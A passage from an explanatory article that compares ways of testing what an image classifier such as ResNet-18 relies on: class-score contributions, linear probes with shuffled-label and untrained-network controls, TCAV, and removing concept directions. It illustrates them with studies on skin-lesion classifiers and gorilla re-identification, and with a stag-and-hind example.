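Dragging pictures can't show her what the network uses to make its decisions, because the network makes no decision when she drags them. *DeepVA* removes ResNet-18's classifier and describes the model behind the map as the classifier's replacement. The map therefore shows what a new method can get out of the features, which may differ from what the original classifier did with them. It also covers only the last layer, after pooling. A drag changes only the distances between pictures, so ResNet-18 would still label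 every photograph as before.

### Putting the classifier back

The discarded layer comes with the downloaded network, so the user can simply put it back. Written out, its score for class $c$ is

$$s_c = b_c + \sum_{k=1}^{512} v_{ck}\, x_k$$

Here $x_k$ is the value of feature $k$ for the photograph, $v_{ck}$ is the classifier's weight for feature $k$ and class $c$, and $b_c$ is a constant. The classifier's weights were set by training on ImageNet and are unrelated to the feature weights on the map. The network chooses between two classes $a$ and $b$ by the difference between their scores, and feature $k$ contributes exactly $(v_{ak} - v_{bk})\,x_k$ to that difference.

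A feature with a value of 2.0 shifts the gap between the two classes' scores by 0.02 if its classifier weights for them are 0.02 and 0.01, and by 2.0 if the weights are 0.8 and −0.2. When the network turns the scores into probabilities, the first shift multiplies the odds between the classes by about 1.02 and the second by about 7.4. The feature could have the highest weight on the user's map in both cases.

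A shift of 2.0 changes the answer to class $a$ if the other 511 features put class $b$ ahead by 1.5, but not if they put it ahead by 3. To find out whether a feature makes the network treat stags and hinds differently, the user also has to compare its values in the two groups. If it averages 2.0 for stags and 0.5 for hinds, only the difference of 1.5 contributes to treating them differently. A feature with a value of 2.0 in every picture shifts the gap between the classes equally for all of them.

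She should use the original feature values for this, not the normalised ones that *DeepVA* uses for distances. She also has to choose the classes carefully. ImageNet's 1,000 categories include impala, hartebeest and ibex but no deer, so ResNet-18 must give a stag another label. With so many categories, nearly every feature probably affects some pair of scores a little, so it makes more sense to ask how much a feature matters, and to which choice, than whether the network uses it.

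The calculation is exact, but it covers only the last step. If d_244 responds to both antlers and thick necks, a large contribution from d_244 doesn't show which of the two affected the label.

### Linear probes and their controls

A concept may also involve many features, so checking them one at a time could miss most of its effect. A linear probe is a linear classifier that combines a network's internal values to predict a property, like the one that could test ResNet-18's features for open and closed mouths.

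High accuracy might only show that the probe has learned the task by itself. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) tested this by training probes to predict each word's part of speech from a language model's internal values. The control task gave every distinct word a random part of speech, which a probe could only memorise. A linear probe got 97.2 per cent right on the real task and 71.2 per cent on the control, while a small neural network probe got 97.3 and 92.8 per cent. The linear probe's accuracy on the real task is better evidence about the language model because that probe was worse at memorising.

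Shuffling the labels provides the same check for pictures. *Response Wide Shut?* (2025) used this check for probes on the image features of models that handle both pictures and text. The probes did poorly on the shuffled labels, which supports their results on the real ones.

Researchers can also keep the labels and replace the trained network with an untrained one. Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026) did this in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, using linear probes to predict the position of each figure in computer-drawn scenes of four people and two animals. With a well-tuned probe, the features of the vision transformer DINOv3 accounted for about 90 per cent of the variation in position. The same architecture with random parameters still reached 66 per cent, so much of the trained network's apparent success required no training.

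Kutluozen and colleagues also reversed the calculation and found that the positions accounted for 18 per cent of the variation in the features in the trained network and 2 per cent in the untrained one. A probe can thus read a property very accurately even if most of the variation in the features is unrelated to it. On an equal-weights map, this unrelated variation would probably hide the property.

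None of these controls tests whether the network uses the property. A probe can succeed because the property correlates with something else the network represents. *Canonical Color as a Lens into Concept Decodability* (2026) found that linear probes could identify an object's typical colour from greyscale images. The colour information was related to the kind of object, though the object didn't fully determine it.

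In *ICON decomposition*, Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026) show how this can mislead someone checking a network. They trained a CNN to classify photographs of skin lesions, then tested it on photographs with the image of a microscope lens added. The lens never appeared in the training photographs, so the CNN couldn't have learned to rely on it. But a linear probe could predict the lens from the CNN's features for melanoma. The more strongly the lens correlated with melanoma in the test photographs, the more importance the probe assigned to it, up to 12 per cent of the total for all the concepts and diagnoses.

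Rane and colleagues' own method measures how much of the variation in a layer each concept explains after accounting for the other concepts and the diagnosis. In the last two layers, the lens explained less than 1 per cent of the variation. The method detected the lens in the early layers, because the lens is plainly visible in the pictures, but the CNN had filtered it out by the end. A user whose stags mostly stand in autumn woods could make the same mistake as the probe, and the weights computed from her drags could be wrong in the same way.

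### Concept activation vectors

Testing with concept activation vectors (TCAV) measures how much a concept, such as stripes, matters to a network's score for a class, such as "zebra". Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues introduced it in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017).

The user collects pictures of striped things, sometimes as few as 30, and a set of random pictures. The program trains a linear classifier to tell the two sets apart in one layer of the network. The direction $u$ at right angles to the classifier's boundary is the concept activation vector. For each picture of a zebra, the program then computes how fast the zebra score $h$ changes when the layer's values $f(x)$ move a tiny distance in this direction:

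$$S(x) = \nabla h\big(f(x)\big) \cdot u$$

The TCAV score is the share of zebra pictures for which $S(x)$ is positive. Random pictures also produce a direction, so the program repeats the procedure, typically 500 times with different random sets, and rejects concepts whose scores don't differ consistently from 0.5.

Kim and colleagues tested TCAV on networks for which they knew roughly what each one relied on. They wrote captions on pictures of cabs, cucumbers and zebras, and trained four networks with different proportions of wrong captions. They then measured each network's accuracy on pictures without captions to see whether it relied on the picture or the caption. For cabs, all four networks relied mainly on the picture. For cucumbers, what a network relied on depended on the captions it was trained with. The TCAV scores closely followed both patterns. Fifty people who looked at saliency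 maps for two of the networks correctly identified whether the picture or the caption mattered more only 52 per cent of the time, when guessing would give 50.

*DeepVA* cites this work but didn't apply TCAV to antlers. Doing so at ResNet-18's pooled layer is easy, but the usual score would be uninformative. The class score there is a weighted sum, so its rate of change is the same for every picture:

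$$S = \sum_{k=1}^{512} v_{ck}\, u_k$$

If $S$ is positive for one picture, it is positive for all of them, so the TCAV score can only be 0 or 1, even if the effect is tiny. The size of $S$ is a better measure of the effect. If the concept direction lies along a single feature, $S$ is that feature's classifier weight. In earlier layers, $S$ can vary from picture to picture, so the share of positive values is more informative there. *α-TCAV* (2026) replaces the yes-or-no count with smooth scores.

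Later tests of TCAV have had mixed results. In *Testing concept-level audits of melanoma classifiers with diffusion counterfactuals*, Rahman, Islam and colleagues (2026) trained 16 classifiers, each to detect one known property of skin lesions. They matched the training pictures on six other properties, so that those properties gave little help in detecting the chosen one. TCAV identified the right property for 11 of the 12 CNNs but for none of the four vision transformers. The researchers' own method generates pictures of lesions while turning one property up or down. It identified the right property for all 16 classifiers, although turning up one property often changed others too.

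TCAV's results also varied a lot between classifiers that differed only in their random starting point, with an average correlation of 0.32, compared with 0.88 for the generated pictures. Some of this instability may come from the choice of random pictures, which *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (2025) identifies as a reason results shift between runs. Rahman and colleagues also trained a classifier on shuffled diagnoses, and its largest TCAV effect was 83 per cent as large as the typical value for real melanoma classifiers, so a high score means little without such a comparison.

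### Removing or adding a direction

TCAV estimates the effect of a tiny step. A researcher can also remove the whole concept direction from the network's internal values and let the network finish its calculation. If $h$ is now the list of values in a layer and $u$ has length 1, removal gives

$$h' = h - (h \cdot u)\,u$$

At ResNet-18's pooled layer, this changes the gap between the scores for classes $a$ and $b$ by $-(h \cdot u)\sum_k (v_{ak} - v_{bk})u_k$. This is the class-score check applied to a mixture of features. *Contrastive Concept Importance* (2026) measures such changes for 202 pairs of classes, including beagle and English foxhound.

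*Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence* (2025) removed and added concepts in a ResNet-18 that classifies scenes. The network labelled one photograph "driveway" with 69 per cent confidence. When the researchers replaced the road concept with a building concept, the label became "apartment building" with 22 per cent confidence. When they replaced the building with an aeroplane, it became "runway" with 57 per cent. Both times, the label stayed the same after they removed the old concept and changed only when they added the new one. The changes make sense, but this is a single photograph.

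An unchanged label doesn't show that the network ignores a concept. The rest of the picture may be enough to keep the label, or the network may hold the same information in more than one place. Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, explains the second possibility with a property stored as two equal numbers. The researcher deletes the number that a probe reads. If the network uses the other number, its answers stay the same even though it relies on the property. If it uses the deleted number, its answers get worse, but a new probe can still read the property from the other number.

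This happened in the models Jiang tested, which processed sequences such as strings of brackets. In one of them, a probe predicted the depth of the brackets perfectly. After Jiang deleted the probe's direction, a newly trained probe did just as well. He then deleted one direction after another until no linear probe did better than chance. Doing this to two larger, pretrained models reduced their accuracy by 71 and 89 per cent in relative terms, while deleting the same number of random directions reduced it by less than 3 per cent.

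Even this may not show what a particular decision depends on. *Inference Dynamics* (2026) warns that an image classifier may still rely on a cue even when a linear probe fails to find the corresponding concept. Its method works on one cue in one picture and aims for the internal values that the classifier would compute if the cue were missing. For antlers, this again requires a matching picture of the stag without them.

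*Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (Huang and Chang, 2025) reports clear mismatches between probes and interventions in a vision transformer that counts black shapes. The transformer divides a picture into patches and keeps a list of values for each patch, plus one for the whole picture. Huang and Chang took the values for a shape's patch in a picture with two shapes and copied them into the calculation for a picture with one. In the middle layers, this could change the answer from 1 to 2, although probes on such patches were not very accurate. In the final layers, probes read the total count from a single patch more than 90 per cent of the time, but copying its values had no effect because the answer by then depended on the values for the whole picture.

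ResNet-18's classifier receives all 512 pooled features, so none of them is cut off in this way. But the result for the middle layers matters for failed groupings too. If a property can be hard to read and still affect the answer, antlers may affect the network's labels even when the map doesn't separate stags from hinds.

### Sex and age in gorillas

In *What Does Animal Re-Identification Learn?*, Nolting, Schild and colleagues (2026) combined probes and interventions on a model that is closer to an interactive map. It recognises individual gorillas in photographs by comparing distances, without a classifier. The researchers further trained DINOv3 to place pictures of the same gorilla close together, using about 45,000 pictures and without giving it the animals' sex or age.

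Linear probes could nevertheless predict sex and age group for gorillas that were new to the model. Given one picture of a male and one of a female, the sex probe would give the male the higher score 91 per cent of the time. The age probe would correctly rank an adult and a younger animal 89 per cent of the time. The sex probe did about as well on the original DINOv3, so the information about sex was present before the model was trained to tell individual gorillas apart.

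To test whether the model used a gorilla's sex, Nolting and colleagues shifted each picture's internal values in a middle layer towards the opposite sex. They then let the model finish its calculation and looked at the five nearest pictures of other gorillas. At a moderate strength, the shift switched 24 per cent of the pictures from a match of the same sex to one of the opposite sex. Shifts of the same strength in random directions switched less than 4 per cent. Fewer than 1 per cent of the pictures ended up unusually far from all the others, so the shift had not simply damaged the representation.

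Age gave a different result even though the probe was almost as accurate. The matches changed substantially only when the push was strong enough to move many pictures outside the normal range. Pictures with the same age label formed tighter clusters, and pushing a picture out of its cluster often ruined it, so the result doesn't show that the model ignores age.

The result for sex is good evidence that the direction affects which other gorilla looks most similar. It is weaker evidence about recognising individuals, because the researchers left out all other pictures of the same gorilla. Those pictures lie so close together that steering could not have changed the match if they had been included.

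For a model like this, an equal-weights map approximates the distances the model uses to make decisions, apart from the distortion caused by flattening. After a user drags pictures and the program computes new weights, the map shows distances that the model doesn't use.

### What each method needs

| Method | What the user supplies | What the program measures | What a positive result shows |
|---|---|---|---|
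| Interactive grouping | A few pictures, placed together or apart | Feature weights that fit the arrangement | Some features can separate the groups, if unmoved pictures follow |
| Class-score check | A feature and two classes | The feature's contribution to the gap between their scores | The last layer uses the feature to choose between these classes |
| Linear probe | Labelled pictures with and without the concept | Accuracy on new pictures | The concept, or something that accompanies it, can be read from the layer |
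| TCAV | Examples of the concept, random pictures and a class | The effect of a tiny step on the class score | The score is sensitive to the concept direction |
| Removing or adding a direction | A direction, usually from a probe, and test pictures | Changes in the network's answers | The answers depend on the direction, if random directions do less |

Grouping gives the weakest evidence about the network's decisions, but it also requires the least from the user, who needs neither a labelled set of pictures nor a name for the concept. She can put six pictures into two groups because they look different to her and work out the reason later.

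This also lets her find concepts nobody had listed. The plant scientists, for example, noticed the number of seeds in the edamame pods as they browsed. To test that concept with TCAV, they would have had to think of it beforehand. Rane and colleagues' method measures how much of the variation in a layer the listed concepts leave unexplained, and a large share may mean that the list lacks an important one. The method can't identify the missing concept, but a user might find a candidate by sorting the pictures.

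Nolting and colleagues found what they call a potential shortcut by looking at pictures. In some photographs of females nursing an infant, the areas that counted towards "female" included the infant, so the model may treat an infant as a sign that the adult is female. The researchers didn't test this. Grouping the nursing females on a map could have led someone to the same idea, and the group would provide the first examples for a probe.

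### From a group to a test

The step from a handful of grouped pictures to a labelled set takes the most work. *ProbeScout* (Lv, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes an image-search system that could help. A user can start with a few reference pictures. A language model that handles images describes them and suggests up to six properties they all share, which the user confirms or corrects. The language model then checks for each property in a small sample of the collection, and the program uses its answers to train small probes that score every picture. When the user corrects the results, the program changes how it combines the probes' scores but not the probes themselves, much as re-weighting leaves the network unchanged.

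On ten search tasks, ProbeScout found the right pictures more accurately than a language model that checked every picture, while labelling at most 2 per cent of the collection. But Lv and colleagues measure how well the system finds pictures, not how a classifier reaches its decisions. The probes also use features from SigLIP, a model trained on captioned pictures. To study ResNet-18, a researcher would have to train the probes on ResNet-18's features instead.

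A user who has grouped some stags could submit them as reference pictures. The language model might suggest "deer", "antlers" and "bare trees". It lists what the stags share without comparing them with the hinds, so she would have to cross out "deer" herself. She would then collect a few hundred labelled pictures, including stags in green woods and hinds among bare trees, and train one probe for antlers and another for bare trees. She would also train probes on shuffled labels and on an untrained ResNet-18 to see how much of the original probes' accuracy to discount.

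Finally, she could put the classifier back and remove each direction in turn. Suppose removing the antler direction shifts the gap between "impala" and "hartebeest" by 1.8 on average, removing the tree direction shifts it by 0.1, and removing random directions shifts it by up to 0.2. Antlers, or something closely tied to them such as thick necks, would then affect this choice, while removing the tree direction would have no more effect than removing a random one. If removing either direction shifted the gap by only 0.1, her map might still separate stags from hinds well, but she would have no evidence that the difference affects this decision.
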